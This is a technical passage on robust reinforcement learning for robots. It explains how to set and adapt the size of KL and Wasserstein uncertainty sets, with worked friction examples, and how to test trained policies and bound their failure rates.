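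The bound from Duchi and colleagues applies to the best achievable average, but the designer wants a bound for the policy that training produced. Lam therefore requires the bound to hold for all candidate decisions at once. The radius then depends on the largest of many correlated chi-square variables, one for each decision, and lies between the values given by the two rules in the table. One degree of freedom is enough for A, B and C because their averages all depend on the same unknown, the share of slick floors. A neural network can represent policies that fail in many different ways, so it needs a larger radius, for which nobody has a simple formula.

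### Wasserstein balls and the number of parameters

The radius of a Wasserstein ball can be based on how far n random draws typically lie from the distribution that produced them. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) bounds the average distance by a constant times n^(−1/2) for one parameter and n^(−1/d) for d parameters when d is at least three. For two parameters, the bound includes a logarithm. With six parameters, halving the bound takes 2⁶ = 64 times as much data, so a designer with 50 robots would need 3,200.

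The rate can't be improved for a uniform distribution over a cube. If we divide the cube into n equal cells with sides of n^(−1/d) and draw n points at random, about 37 percent of the cells stay empty. The probability in the empty cells has to be moved from draws in other cells, and most of it must travel a distance comparable to the side of a cell. With 64 robots and six parameters, each cell still spans half the full range of each parameter.

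In *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turn the corresponding probability bound into a radius. The probability that the true distribution lies outside the ball is at most c₁ exp(−c₂ n ρ^d) for d of at least three and ρ of at most one. Setting this equal to the accepted failure probability β gives

ρ = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂ n) )^(1/d).

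The bound requires the parameters to have a light-tailed distribution, which holds whenever their range is bounded. Its constants come from a general proof and make the ball larger than necessary, so Yang (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control*, recommends using the data to choose the radius.

A few discrete values are much easier to cover than a continuous range. Fournier and Guillin show that the empirical distribution of n samples from a two-point distribution converges at the rate n^(−1/2) in any dimension. For the three frictions, under a normal approximation, 95 percent of samples of 50 floors fall within about 0.052 of the true distribution, and 95 percent of samples of 500 fall within 0.016. These radii select C and A, as do the KL radii that cover all the shares.

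Several later results avoid the slow rate by giving up coverage of the true distribution. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that a performance guarantee doesn't require coverage, though coverage is sufficient for one. Blanchet and colleagues look for the smallest ball containing at least one distribution whose best decision is also best for the true distribution. The ball's radius shrinks like 1/√n, so halving the radius takes four times the data in any dimension. But *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) notes that this result is only asymptotic, so it gives little assurance when the data come from only 50 robots.

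Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves a version for finite samples. With a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, the true loss of every candidate decision is at most its worst loss in the ball plus a remainder of order 1/n. The reasoning is similar to that in the KL case. The robust loss exceeds the nominal loss by roughly the radius times a measure of how steeply the loss varies, and the same steepness controls the sampling error. Gao's conditions restrict the true distribution, the steepness or smoothness of the loss, and the variety of candidate decisions. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) reports that no earlier work had combined this rate with a bound with no remainder in a general setting, and aims to do so.

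If a robot falls over when friction drops below some value, its return jumps at that value, which violates the steepness condition. A large neural network also allows a great variety of policies. For these reasons, the theorems don't certify the result of using the 1/√n rate to choose a radius in robot learning, though the rate is a reasonable starting point.

### What counts as one observation

In all these formulas, n is the number of independent draws from the distribution that the ball surrounds. For a parameter-level ball, each floor or robot is one draw. A thousand steps on the same floor can determine its friction very precisely, but they still count as one draw. If a designer has 50,000 transitions from 50 floors and sets n = 50,000 instead of 50, the KL radius will be a thousand times too small.

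The number of draws is different when a new random disturbance acts at every step. Yang studies control with a known equation of motion and an unknown distribution of disturbances, such as wind gusts, so each measured gust is a separate draw. He also proves that a radius chosen for a single step gives the same confidence for the whole task, however long it lasts. If the ball contains the true disturbance distribution, the worst-case calculation gives a valid bound at every step, and combining these bounds adds no further chance of error.

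Derman and Mannor apply the formula to a distribution over transition models, estimated from recorded episodes. The dimension is the number of states times the number of actions. A toy problem with ten states and two actions has 20 dimensions, so halving the radius takes about a million times as much data. Below a minimum sample size, their radius equals the diameter of the whole set of possible models, so training becomes minimax over that set.

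### A radius from measurement tolerance

A Wasserstein radius can also be set from the accuracy of the measuring instrument. Suppose the designer measures the friction of each floor with an error of at most 0.05. Moving every measured value to its true value is a valid transport plan with an average distance of at most 0.05. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over all plans, so a radius of 0.05 is enough. It would also be enough if only the average error were at most 0.05. The argument holds for any sample size and any number of parameters, though with several parameters the designer adds up the scaled tolerances. In the friction example, the radius of 0.05 selects C.

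However, the Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 allows much larger errors than the tolerance does. The adversary can move a sixth of the probability from friction 0.5 to 0.2, although no floor's measurement is wrong by 0.3. For the smoothed version of policy A, whose return falls gradually around a friction of 0.35, the nominal average is 87.6. The lowest average within the tolerance is 83.0, which occurs when every floor is 0.05 slicker than measured, but the lowest in the ball is 70.5. A designer who trusts the tolerance should therefore limit how far each value may move, which requires only a search within 0.05 of each measured friction.

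When the measured floors are a sample from a larger population, measurement tolerance and sampling error add up. The measured distribution is within 0.05 of the true distribution over the 50 floors, which is within about 0.052 of the population distribution. By the triangle inequality, a radius of about 0.10 covers both errors, and at that radius B replaces C. If the robot will work on just one measured floor, the sampling term is unnecessary. A KL ball can't account for the tolerance, because moving a floor from 0.50 to 0.49 puts probability where p0 has none.

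### Choosing the radius on held-out systems

Instead of deriving the radius from a bound, the designer can try several and see which gives the best policy on real systems that played no part in training. Gao describes cross-validation, a form of this, as common practice. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe the procedures in detail for investment portfolios:

- **Holdout:** Build the ball from 80 percent of the observations, solve the problem at many radii, and keep the radius that performs best on the other 20 percent.
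- **Cross-validation:** Divide the data into five parts, hold out each in turn, average the five best radii and solve again with all the data.
- **Bootstrap:** Draw many new datasets from the original one with replacement, each of which leaves out about a third of the observations. Choose the smallest radius at which the promised worst case holds on the left-out observations in, for example, 90 percent of the datasets.

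In simulated markets with ten assets, performance on new data improved as the radius grew, up to a critical value, and then deteriorated. The probability that the worst-case bound held rose sharply toward one near the same radius. The researchers saw this pattern in all their simulations but could not prove it. Compared with a single holdout, cross-validation improved performance slightly and made the bounds much more reliable. The bootstrap was cautious, and its bounds held noticeably more often than the target. Choosing the radius for performance can make the bound less reliable, so the designer has to decide which matters more.

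The procedures take a lot of work to apply to robots. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compared 28 radii. With five-fold cross-validation, comparing that many would take 140 training runs, followed by hardware trials of every policy. The held-out units must also be whole floors or robots, because episodes held out from a floor that also supplied training data would test the policy on a friction value it has already seen.

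Small held-out sets can easily mislead. Suppose 30 percent of floors are actually slick, so C beats A by 5 points on average. On ten random held-out floors, A scores higher if at most one is slick, which has a 15 percent chance, and the policies tie if exactly two are slick, which has a 23 percent chance. C therefore scores higher in only 62 percent of trials, even if each floor's return is free of noise. Still, trials on real systems are the only method here whose results reflect errors in the simulator itself.

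### Plotting nominal return against worst return

When no real systems are available, the designer can at least measure how much average return is given up for robustness. A radius sweep trains one policy at each of several radii and plots its average return under p0 against its lowest average return over the distributions in a ball. The sweep must use the same evaluation ball for every policy. If it evaluated each policy on the ball used in training, policies trained at larger radii would look worse simply because their evaluation balls were larger.

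In the friction example, switching from policy A to C lowers nominal return by 5 points, and switching from C to B lowers it by another 11.5. In a KL ball of radius 1, the first switch raises the worst average by 24.4 points and the second raises it by another 9.2, so the switch to C looks worthwhile but the further switch to B does not. In a ball of radius 0.1, the first switch raises the worst average by only 2.9 points, and B is worse than C on both measures. The designer must therefore still decide which distributions are plausible, and the plot provides no guarantee about the real robot. It is most useful when one policy looks good across a wide range of evaluation balls, because the exact radius then hardly matters.

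### What coverage means for a simulator

Designers can easily apply the statistical rules to the wrong sample. A simulator can quickly draw 10,000 friction values from p0, and with n = 10,000 the first rule gives a radius of 0.0003. But those draws contain no information about real floors, so a ball of that size gives no protection if p0 is wrong. It covers the error made by replacing p0 with a finite sample from it. This is a legitimate use, and Duchi and colleagues include problems in which the distribution is known and only the average is hard to compute.

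A p0 set by hand has no sampling error at all, so there is no n to enter. The designer can invent one by asking how many measured floors would be as trustworthy as the guess, but then the 95 percent is also an invention. It is more direct to state the most extreme distribution that still seems plausible and compute its distance from p0. If slick floors might make up 30 percent instead of 10, with the other two kinds keeping their proportions, the KL radius is

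0.3 log(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.154.

The Wasserstein radius is 0.06 if the additional slick floors all replace floors with friction 0.5. Both radii lead to choosing C, which is guaranteed to earn at least 75 on average if at most 30 percent of floors are slick. The designer can defend or reject that condition without knowing any statistics, which is harder with a value of ρ alone. When p0 expresses a belief about one robot instead of variation across many, measurement tolerance is again easier to justify than a sampling rule.

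Even samples from real floors describe only the population at the time of the survey. If the robots later move to wet warehouses or their tyres wear smooth, the true distribution changes and the 95 percent guarantee no longer applies.

Covering the parameters also doesn't account for physics that the simulator lacks. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) relaxes the assumption of independent transitions to a process whose statistics don't drift and whose long runs are representative, but it still assumes that the simulator matches the real machine at some parameter setting. Otherwise, there may be no true parameter value to cover. For example, the friction value that best fits slow driving may differ from the one that best fits a skid, because each value also compensates for something missing from the tyre model.

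Suppose the simulator overstates a policy's return by up to δ, even at the best-fitting parameters. The guarantee of 79.1 for C then becomes 79.1 − δ. Enlarging the ball doesn't reduce δ, though it may happen to produce a more conservative policy. The designer can't measure δ once and reuse it, because it depends on the policy, and training favours policies whose returns the simulator overstates. To estimate δ, the designer has to test the finished policy on the real machine.

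### From a fixed price to a radius

Some methods fix the dual variable, which is the penalty per unit of distance, instead of the radius. To find the resulting radius, the program computes the worst-case distribution for the current policy and measures its distance from p0.

For a KL ball with price β, the conversion is approximately

ρ ≈ variance of the return across parameters / (2β²)

when ρ is small. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the general form of this relation for smooth φ-divergences. The variance belongs to the current policy, so the radius changes whenever training changes how unevenly the policy performs. At β = 44.1, the exact radius is 0.55 for A, 0.10 for C and 0.006 for B. The fragile policy faces a ball almost 90 times as large as the cautious one.

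The radius may rise and fall within one training run. At first the robot fails on every floor, so its returns are nearly equal and the radius is tiny. When it learns to drive on rough floors but not on slick ones, the variance of its returns grows, and so does the radius. As it learns to cope with slick floors, the radius shrinks again.

For a Wasserstein ball, the radius depends on how steeply the return changes with the parameters. With a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance and a large λ, the adversary moves each parameter value by about the slope of the return divided by λ, so a policy with half the slope faces moves half as long. If the penalty uses unsquared distance, the radius can fall to zero, as it does for C at λ = 200. Once training reaches C, the objective becomes the nominal average, under which A is better. Training could then drift back toward A until the radius becomes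 positive again.

Yang applies the Wasserstein dual separately at each state of a sequential problem. The best λ generally differs from state to state, so a fixed λ gives the adversary a different radius at each state. But with a fixed λ that is large enough, Yang can obtain the optimal controller for linear systems with quadratic costs from one matrix equation. As λ grows, this controller approaches the ordinary one that assumes the nominal distribution.

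For a parameter-level KL ball, there is little reason to fix β instead of the radius ρ, since finding β for a chosen ρ takes only a short search after each batch. If a method does fix λ or β, the program should record the radius at every iteration, because two runs with the same setting may train against balls of very different sizes.

### How published methods chose their radius

The robot-learning experiments described earlier mostly compared a few settings and did not calibrate a radius to data from real machines. Rajeswaran and colleagues tried four training fractions on the simulated hopper, and going from the worst tenth to the worst twentieth lowered both the mean return and the 10th percentile. Jiang and colleagues also used the worst tenth. Abdullah and colleagues tried several sizes of their constraint, while Sinha and colleagues, like Ren and Majumdar, fixed a penalty instead of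 a radius.

Averaging over the worst tenth of returns is far more pessimistic than any sampling rule. If returns are normally distributed across parameters, this average is 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, the same as the worst average in a KL ball of radius 1.54. The one-degree-of-freedom rule gives a radius that large only if n, the number of measured robots, is at most 0.88. With 50 robots, its radius would be about 57 times smaller.

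## Changing the radius during training or after deployment

A radius that suits the finished policy may be too large early in training, and data from the real robot may later show that the radius was a poor choice. A designer can raise the radius during training, choose among policies trained at different radii, or redraw the ball using new data.

### Why a large radius can stall training

Suppose an untrained policy spins its wheels on the slick floor, and small changes to it raise the return only on the two rougher floors, which have 90 percent of the weight under p0. Once the policy earns even one point more on the rougher floors than on the slick one, the worst distribution in a KL ball of radius 1 cuts their weight to 31 percent. The size of the lead doesn't matter because, with a fixed radius, the weights don't depend on the scale of the returns. At a radius of 2.303 or more, the rougher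 floors have no weight, so the gradient is zero. The policy then never learns to drive on them, which might have been the first step toward driving on the slick floor.

With a ball around each transition, the adversary lowers the value of every state, so good and bad actions can look almost equally poor. To counter early instability, Rajeswaran and colleagues delayed selection until a time fixed in advance, which was already a schedule with a single jump.

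### Raising the radius as the policy copes: DR-SPCRL

Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, let the policy's own progress set the pace. Their method, DR-SPCRL, places a KL ball of radius ρ around the next-state distribution at every state and action. By the KL dual, the robust value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max over β > 0 of { −β log E[exp(−V(s′)/β)] − βρ }.

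The schedule needs to know how much the robust return falls when ρ rises slightly. Let β* be the best β. The term −βρ falls by β* per unit of radius. The best β also changes, but this has no first-order effect because β* already maximizes the expression. The next state's value V(s′) falls too, since the larger radius applies at every later step. Together,

slope of Q(s, a) = γ × (−β*(s, a) + average slope of V(s′)),

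where the average is over the worst-case next states. Applying the same equation to the next state, and then to the one after it, gives

slope of robust return = −E[γβ*₀ + γ²β*₁ + γ³β*₂ + …] = −γβ̄/(1 − γ),

where β*₀, β*₁ and so on are the dual variables at successive steps and β̄ is their discounted average. With γ = 0.99, the slope is −99β̄. For a parameter-level ball it would be −β alone, because the adversary uses the radius only once per episode.

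DR-SPCRL chooses the radius that maximizes the robust return minus a penalty c(ρ − ρ_target)², where c is a pacing parameter. After each policy update, it takes one step of size η toward that maximum:

ρ_new = ρ − η [ γβ̄/(1 − γ) + 2c(ρ − ρ_target) ].

A large β̄ means that extra robustness would greatly reduce the current policy's performance, so it lowers the radius, while the penalty raises it toward the target. The program keeps the result between zero and the target. A neural network supplies β* for each state and action, and the program averages these values over recorded steps to get β̄. Those steps come from the ordinary simulator, although the derivation requires an average under the worst-case transitions.

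### Where the radius stops

The radius stops changing when the push and the pull are equal, which happens at a distance of

ρ_target − ρ = γβ̄ / (2c(1 − γ))

below the target. With γ = 0.99, β̄ = 0.5 and c = 100, the gap is about 0.25, so a run with a target of 1 ends at 0.75. Raising c to 1,000 reduces the gap to 0.025, but the radius then rises almost regardless of how the policy is doing, which brings back the problem of starting with a large ball. The gap also depends on the units of the reward. Doubling all rewards doubles β̄ and therefore the gap, unless the designer doubles c as well.

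The theorem in the paper contains the same gap. After T iterations, the difference in robust return between the target radius and the radius reached is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus

(γβ̄/(1 − γ))² / (2c) × (1 + L/(2c)),

where L limits how fast the gradients change with the radius. The leading part is the slope multiplied by the gap, or about 12 points in the example. Further training doesn't reduce it. A companion bound shows that the policy is nearly stationary at the target radius, again up to an error that only a larger c reduces. The theorem states both bounds for the last iteration, but the proof establishes them for an iteration picked at random.

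The rule can be adapted to the friction example by using a parameter-level ball, a slope of −β, a target of 1 and c = 50. The radius then settles at 0.56 for policy A, 0.82 for C and 0.95 for B. This rule gives the most fragile policy, A, the smallest ball, whereas a fixed β gave it the largest. The result also depends on the starting radius. From 0.05, the radius rises for C but falls to zero for A. Since A is the best policy at radius zero, training could stay there.

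The radius gets stuck because the worst average over a KL ball falls most steeply when the radius ρ is near zero, where it is about √(2ρ) standard deviations below the mean. The slope and the exact dual variable grow without limit as ρ shrinks, which also violates the theorem's smoothness assumption. Satheesh and colleagues nevertheless started at zero and report smooth growth toward the target. Their test tasks run in MuJoCo, which is deterministic. As with DR-SAC's pendulum, an exact KL ball around a transition then contains only that transition, so the exact dual variable is zero. With β̄ at zero, the update closes a fixed share of the remaining gap at every step, regardless of what the policy can do. Satheesh and colleagues credit the smooth curves to the pacing parameter and a limit on the step size, but a dual variable with little effect would produce similar curves.

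### How well the schedule worked

The tests covered four simulated robots and three learning algorithms, each trained for a million steps with a target radius of 1. Satheesh and colleagues then evaluated the policies with random actions, noisy observations or altered physics. The physics test rescaled each MuJoCo parameter independently at the start of an episode and held it fixed until the end. This resembles drawing ξ from a distribution, even though the training balls were transition-level. The table gives mean returns over five training runs for a two-legged walker trained with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm.

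| Training | Rescaled by up to 10% | Up to 20% | Up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 1,624.5 | 1,199.6 | 610.7 |
| Fixed radius of 1 | 477.1 | 443.9 | 293.1 |
| Radius drawn at random | 642.0 | 561.3 | 367.7 |
| Radius raised linearly | 895.8 | 734.0 | 512.3 |
| DR-SPCRL | **2,014.5** | **1,439.5** | **635.9** |

The method in the third row, which the paper calls "domain randomization", randomizes the radius rather than the physical parameters. None of the policies trained on varied masses or frictions, so the experiment doesn't compare the schedule with domain randomization in the usual sense.

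The fixed radius did far worse than no robustness, which supports the claim that a large ball can stall learning. The schedule's lead over ordinary PPO is less certain. At 20 percent the 95 percent intervals overlap, with 1,439.5 ± 248.5 for the schedule and 1,199.6 ± 446.5 for PPO. The lead also shrinks from 24 percent to 4 percent as the physics changes more, whereas a more robust policy's lead should grow. On this task, the schedule may therefore have helped mainly by improving training. Satheesh and colleagues similarly suggest that the worst-case perturbations add variety and keep the policy out of poor local optima.

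Results elsewhere varied. On the half-cheetah with PPO and rescaling of up to 50 percent, the schedule clearly outperformed ordinary PPO (935.4 ± 146.1 against 385.5 ± 227.2). On the hopper with DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, the schedule scored 992.7 ± 543.8 at 10 percent, less than the random radius (1,216.6 ± 269.8) and the linear schedule (1,067.1 ± 379.6), though these intervals overlap widely. Over all perturbations, Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1 percent over the second-strongest method. The schedule came first or second in 154 of 180 comparisons.

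They also ran WR²L, the method that searches for a single worst parameter vector, and it got almost no return on the half-cheetah and the walker, which they attribute to excessive conservatism. But Abdullah and colleagues had reported returns of around 4,500 for WR²L on the half-cheetah, so the new result may be partly due to the implementation or settings.

### One policy for each radius: DiAMetR

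A schedule still ends with one policy and one radius. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) postponed choosing the radius until the robot was in use. Their method, DiAMetR, trains a separate meta-policy for each of nine radii. Each meta-policy is a recurrent network that adapts to a new task within an episode or two.

The ball is parameter-level because it surrounds a distribution over tasks, and each task stays fixed while the policy adapts to it. Its distance is the reverse KL divergence. An autoencoder first learns to represent each task as a short vector, so that the adversary can reach tasks outside the training range. The vectors for the training tasks roughly follow a standard normal distribution, and the adversary is another normal distribution over these vectors. At the largest radius, 0.8, the adversary's mean can shift by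 about 1.3 standard deviations if its spread stays the same.

For each radius, training alternates between three updates:

1. Improve the meta-policy on tasks drawn from the adversary's distribution.
2. Change that distribution to lower the meta-policy's return, with a penalty for divergence from the training distribution.
3. Raise the penalty if the divergence exceeds the radius, and lower it otherwise.

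Ajay and colleagues also calculate the cost of a wrong radius, in a simplified problem where a robot searches for a hidden goal. Most training goals lie in one region, and a small share b lies elsewhere. The regret is one divided by the probability of visiting the goal in an episode, which is the average number of episodes needed to find it. The ball uses total variation. If the true shift is ε₁ and the policy trained for ε₂, then for some distribution within ε₁ the extra regret is at least

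(m + 1/m − 2) × √( e₁(1 − e₁) × goals inside the region × goals outside it ),

where e₁ and e₂ are the largest shares of outside goals that the two radii allow, up to the share in a uniform distribution, and m = √( (1/e₂ − 1) / (1/e₁ − 1) ). The formula treats m and 1/m alike, so a radius can be costly by being too large as well as too small.

For example, with 50 goals inside the region, 50 outside, b = 0.01 and a true shift of 0.09, a tenth of the goals the robot faces lie outside. A policy trained for this shift needs 80 episodes on average, compared with 104 for one trained at radius zero and 100 for one trained to search everywhere equally. A policy trained for an outside share of 0.2 instead of 0.1 needs only 82.5. A few well-spaced radii can therefore cover a wide range of shifts with few extra episodes.

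At test time, DiAMetR chooses among its policies by Thompson sampling, a method that runs the policies that have done well more often but keeps trying the others. It gets 250 trial meta-episodes, each usually consisting of two ordinary episodes on one task. Ajay and colleagues tested four simulated environments:

- a four-legged robot walks to a hidden target
- a simple point-like robot moves through wind
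- a gripper searches for an object
- an arm pushes a block to a hidden target

Only the wind changes the dynamics, while the other three vary the target's location. Wind speeds went up to 0.05 in training and 0.09 in testing.

In Ajay and colleagues' experiments, DiAMetR matched or beat three other meta-learning methods fine-tuned with the same number of trials, and its lead grew as the shift got larger. Choosing the radius at test time generally worked better than fixing it at the middle or largest value, but fixing it at the middle value did about as well when the walking robot received a reward for every bit of progress.

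### When a robot can afford the trials

For a simulated point robot, 250 meta-episodes come to 30,000 steps, and the trials for the four-legged robot add up to 100,000. Ajay and colleagues found that SAC needed over a million steps to learn the shifted tasks, even after pretraining. The physical trail-riding bicycle that Jenelten and colleagues built would need about 21 hours to ride its kilometre-long course 250 times, plus repair time after crashes.

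The number of trials needed to tell two policies apart depends on how close their average returns are and how much those returns vary. If 30 percent of a fleet's floors are slick, C leads A by only 5 points on average, while A's returns vary widely. Each policy would need about 420 random floors before the difference reached two standard errors, and A would slide away on roughly 126 of them. If both policies ran on the same floors, about 84 floors would be enough. A robot that always works on one floor needs far fewer trials. If its returns hardly vary by chance, one run of each policy is nearly enough to identify the better one. These trials select a policy for that robot's own ξ, and the radii only determine which candidates are available.

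Such trials make sense when failures do little harm and conditions stay the same long enough for the choice to be useful. A robot arm that sometimes drops a parcel can try hundreds of grasps in a day, but a walking robot on a staircase can't experiment that freely. Thompson sampling doesn't account for the possibility that one failure may end the experiment.

In the friction example, the designer can avoid most of the risk by running only B. B earns less on slick floors, so the designer can infer from its returns how common those floors are, then use the simulator's returns for A and C to work out which policy would do best on that mix of floors. This requires trusting the simulator about policies that haven't run on the real floors, but it exposes no robot to A's failures.

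### Moving the ball with real data

Running B in this way produces data about the parameters, which the designer can also use to redraw the ball. The result depends on what happens to the old data. Suppose the original survey found 5 slick floors out of 50, and another 50 floors during deployment include 20 slick ones, with the two rougher kinds always in the same proportion to each other. The KL rule for covering all three shares with 95 percent confidence gives:

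| Treatment of the data | Nominal share of slick floors | Radius | Highest share in the ball | Policy selected | Its worst average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old centre, set n = 100 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.18 | A | 81.9 |
| Pool all 100 floors | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.36 | C | 72.0 |
| Use only the 50 new floors | 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.57 | B | 66.4 |

Shrinking the ball without moving it is the worst mistake. The smaller ball gives a lower bound of 81.9 for A, but A would earn 75 if a quarter of the floors were slick and 60 if 40 percent were. Pooling is right if both samples come from the same population, but a difference this large would then arise only about once in a thousand surveys. The floors have probably changed, so the old data should be discarded. The 95 percent confidence also applies only to a single check at a sample size chosen in advance. A designer who recomputes the ball after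 every floor and switches as soon as A looks better will be wrong more often.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (2026) automates the recentring. Its ball is centred on the data observed so far and is updated with each new observation, and the algorithm takes only one small optimization step per round. The method addresses general decision problems, and a robot policy would still need new simulated episodes to adapt as the ball moves.

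For a single robot, new data can shrink uncertainty about its parameters almost to nothing. *Planning to Learn* (2026) argues that always planning for the worst case suits randomness that no data can remove, but is too conservative for learnable quantities such as mass, friction or motor damage. Its controller includes the current parameter estimate in the state, so its plans account for what the robot will learn later. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) combines online parameter estimation with a planner that optimizes a nominal and a robust trajectory together. The paper reports better performance and safety than existing methods, in simulation and on a real quadrotor carrying a payload.

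Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, use a finite list of models instead of a continuous range. An uncrewed aircraft first prepares for every listed kind of threat, then drops the kinds that its observations make implausible. In simulation, it earned more reward and exposed itself less often than planners that used a nominal model or kept the full list. The guarantee holds only while the true model stays on the list. At each stage the method also combines the remaining models into a rectangular set, so it has the extra pessimism described earlier until only one model is left. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) supports keeping the link between states when estimating the uncertainty. Using the parameters that different transitions share produced better policies and stronger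 guarantees from the same data at the same confidence level.

Recentring the uncertainty set can remove much of the need for a large radius. *ASBI* (2025) tunes a simulator over several rounds of informative measurements. In two tests with known particle properties, the median log density at the true values rose from 0 under a uniform prior to more than 2.6 in one and 3.6 in the other, making the density about 13 and 37 times as high. The KL radius needed to reach a small region around the true values therefore falls by roughly 2.6 and 3.6.

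In *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, Yu and Liu (2026) drove a four-wheeled robot with a broken front-left axle over snow, mud and wet grass. When a detector flags unusual motion, a neural network uses the last two seconds of driving to infer a distribution over 13 physical parameters, including wheel damping and friction. It also infers errors in the simulated motion and the terrain map that no parameter setting explains. The program then fine-tunes the policy on simulators drawn from this distribution, with each round taking 0.2 seconds. On snow, the network estimated a damping of about zero for the broken wheel, as expected for a wheel that spins freely.

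Yu and Liu found that a wide distribution can stall fine-tuning in much the same way as a large ball. With very low friction the robot slides, with very high friction it sticks, and in neither case does it collect much reward in the short time available. They therefore add a second policy that decides how far each parameter may stray from its estimated mean:

new value = mean + g × (sampled value − mean), with g between 0 and 1.

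This second policy learns to raise the return, whereas an adversary would lower it. The objective is an average over plausible parameters, and the method offers no worst-case guarantee.

On rough terrain, the full method completed 19 of its 27 runs (70 percent), compared with 14 of 27 (52 percent) for calibrating only the physical parameters and 7 of 27 (26 percent) for fine-tuning on the recorded driving alone. Calibration as a whole clearly helped, but the difference between 19 and 14 successes could be due to chance. All the methods completed every run on laboratory floors. The detector may miss slow changes such as gradual wear, and the fine-tuned policy doesn't return to its earlier behaviour when the old conditions return.

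Narrowing the distribution can make a policy less robust. *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (2025) trained robot-arm policies to handle rope-like objects, using parameter distributions inferred from real recordings. For one short, soft object, the policy trained on a narrower distribution was less robust than the one trained on a better-spread distribution. The narrower-distribution policy earned the best possible reward in two of four real trials, and its behaviour was useful in only one. Four trials are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the earlier warning about narrow, slightly wrong fits.

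The new policy can also change the data. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) studies a vehicle near pedestrians, who react to how it drives. A radius of two metres around a pedestrian's predicted path may be reliable under the current policy but too small under a bolder one. The method therefore updates the radius after each batch of real runs and allows for the shift that the next policy will cause. Similarly, the best-fitting friction value may depend on how the robot drives. A ball that has shrunk around data from B's slow driving may then exclude the value that best describes A's skids.

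## Testing the trained policy and finding what went wrong

Training scores a policy on the simulator parameters it samples, under the worst distribution its search finds. If the search misses a failure, the final score is too high, and the training log won't show the error. Deciding whether to accept the policy therefore requires a separate test.

### A test procedure

1. Freeze the policy and write down the pass marks.
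2. Draw fresh parameters from p0 and measure the average return and the failure rate.
3. Recompute the worst distribution for the frozen policy, using a stronger search than training did.
4. Sweep each parameter past its training range, then do the same for risky pairs.
5. Run hardware trials in stages, starting where a failure does the least harm.

For policy C, trained against a KL ball of radius 0.1, a sensible pass mark might be a worst average of 75, slightly below the 77.2 computed earlier. Freezing the policy before testing matters because testing more versions makes it more likely that an unreliable one passes by luck. If a designer tests 20 versions that are all slightly too unreliable, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The designer should then test the chosen version once more, on draws not used to choose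 it.

The search in step 3 can be much more thorough than the one in training because the policy no longer changes. With a KL ball, the tester can use more draws and more episodes per draw, which also reduces the small-batch errors described earlier. With a Wasserstein ball, the search should start from many points and shouldn't rely on gradients alone. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) uses 4,096 parallel simulations to fit simulators to real legged robots with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples a cloud of candidates and repeatedly moves and reshapes it around the best ones. A tester could use the same method to look for the parameters where a policy earns the lowest return, then run new episodes there to check that the low returns weren't due to chance.

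With six parameters, sweeping each one alone over 20 values takes 120 settings, and sweeping all 15 pairs on ten-by-ten grids takes another 1,500. A full grid with ten values per parameter would take a million. Pairs that strain the same part of the system should be tried first, such as a heavy payload with weak motors, or low friction with a long delay. For policy C, the friction sweep might run from 0.05 to 1.0 instead of from 0.2 to 0.8, in steps small enough to catch a sudden drop in performance.

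Lee also recommends testing the policy on held-out delays and sensor conditions, then validating it on hardware in stages. A legged robot can first walk under a crane that catches it if it falls, then slowly on a level floor, and only later at full speed or with a payload. When Bjelonic and colleagues tried a policy trained without a fitted motor model, the robot failed to walk forward and the crane caught it.

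### How far a failure rate can rise

Suppose a policy fails in 1 percent of episodes under p0. To see how high the rate can go within a KL ball, sort all episodes into failures and successes. Merging outcomes in this way can never increase the KL divergence. If f is the failure rate under p0 and f_q the rate under q, then

f_q log(f_q / f) + (1 − f_q) log((1 − f_q) / (1 − f)) ≤ D(q‖p0) ≤ ρ.

With f = 0.01 and f_q = 0.055, the left-hand side is 0.0938 − 0.0440 = 0.0498. The failure rate can therefore reach about 5.5 percent in a ball of radius 0.05. At radius 0.1, it can reach about 8 percent.

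The rate gets that high only if ξ alone determines whether the policy fails. If every parameter value has the same 1 percent chance of failure, the rate is 1 percent under every q. Rerunning the failed episodes with the same ξ but new random numbers helps distinguish the two cases. If the policy keeps failing at those values, the adversary can raise the failure rate by making them more likely.

The 1 percent failure rate also needs evidence. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 percent completes n independent rollouts, each with its own draw of ξ, without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 299. About 300 failure-free rollouts therefore support, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate of at most 1 percent under p0 and at most 5.5 percent anywhere in the ball of radius 0.05. Allowing one failure raises the required number of rollouts to 473.

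A designer who wants at most 1 percent failures throughout the ball needs a failure rate under p0 of about 0.0025 percent, which takes about 120,000 failure-free rollouts to support. That is about 30 batches of 4,096 parallel simulations, but too many rollouts to run on hardware. Ten failure-free hardware trials are compatible with a failure rate of 26 percent, and five with 45 percent.

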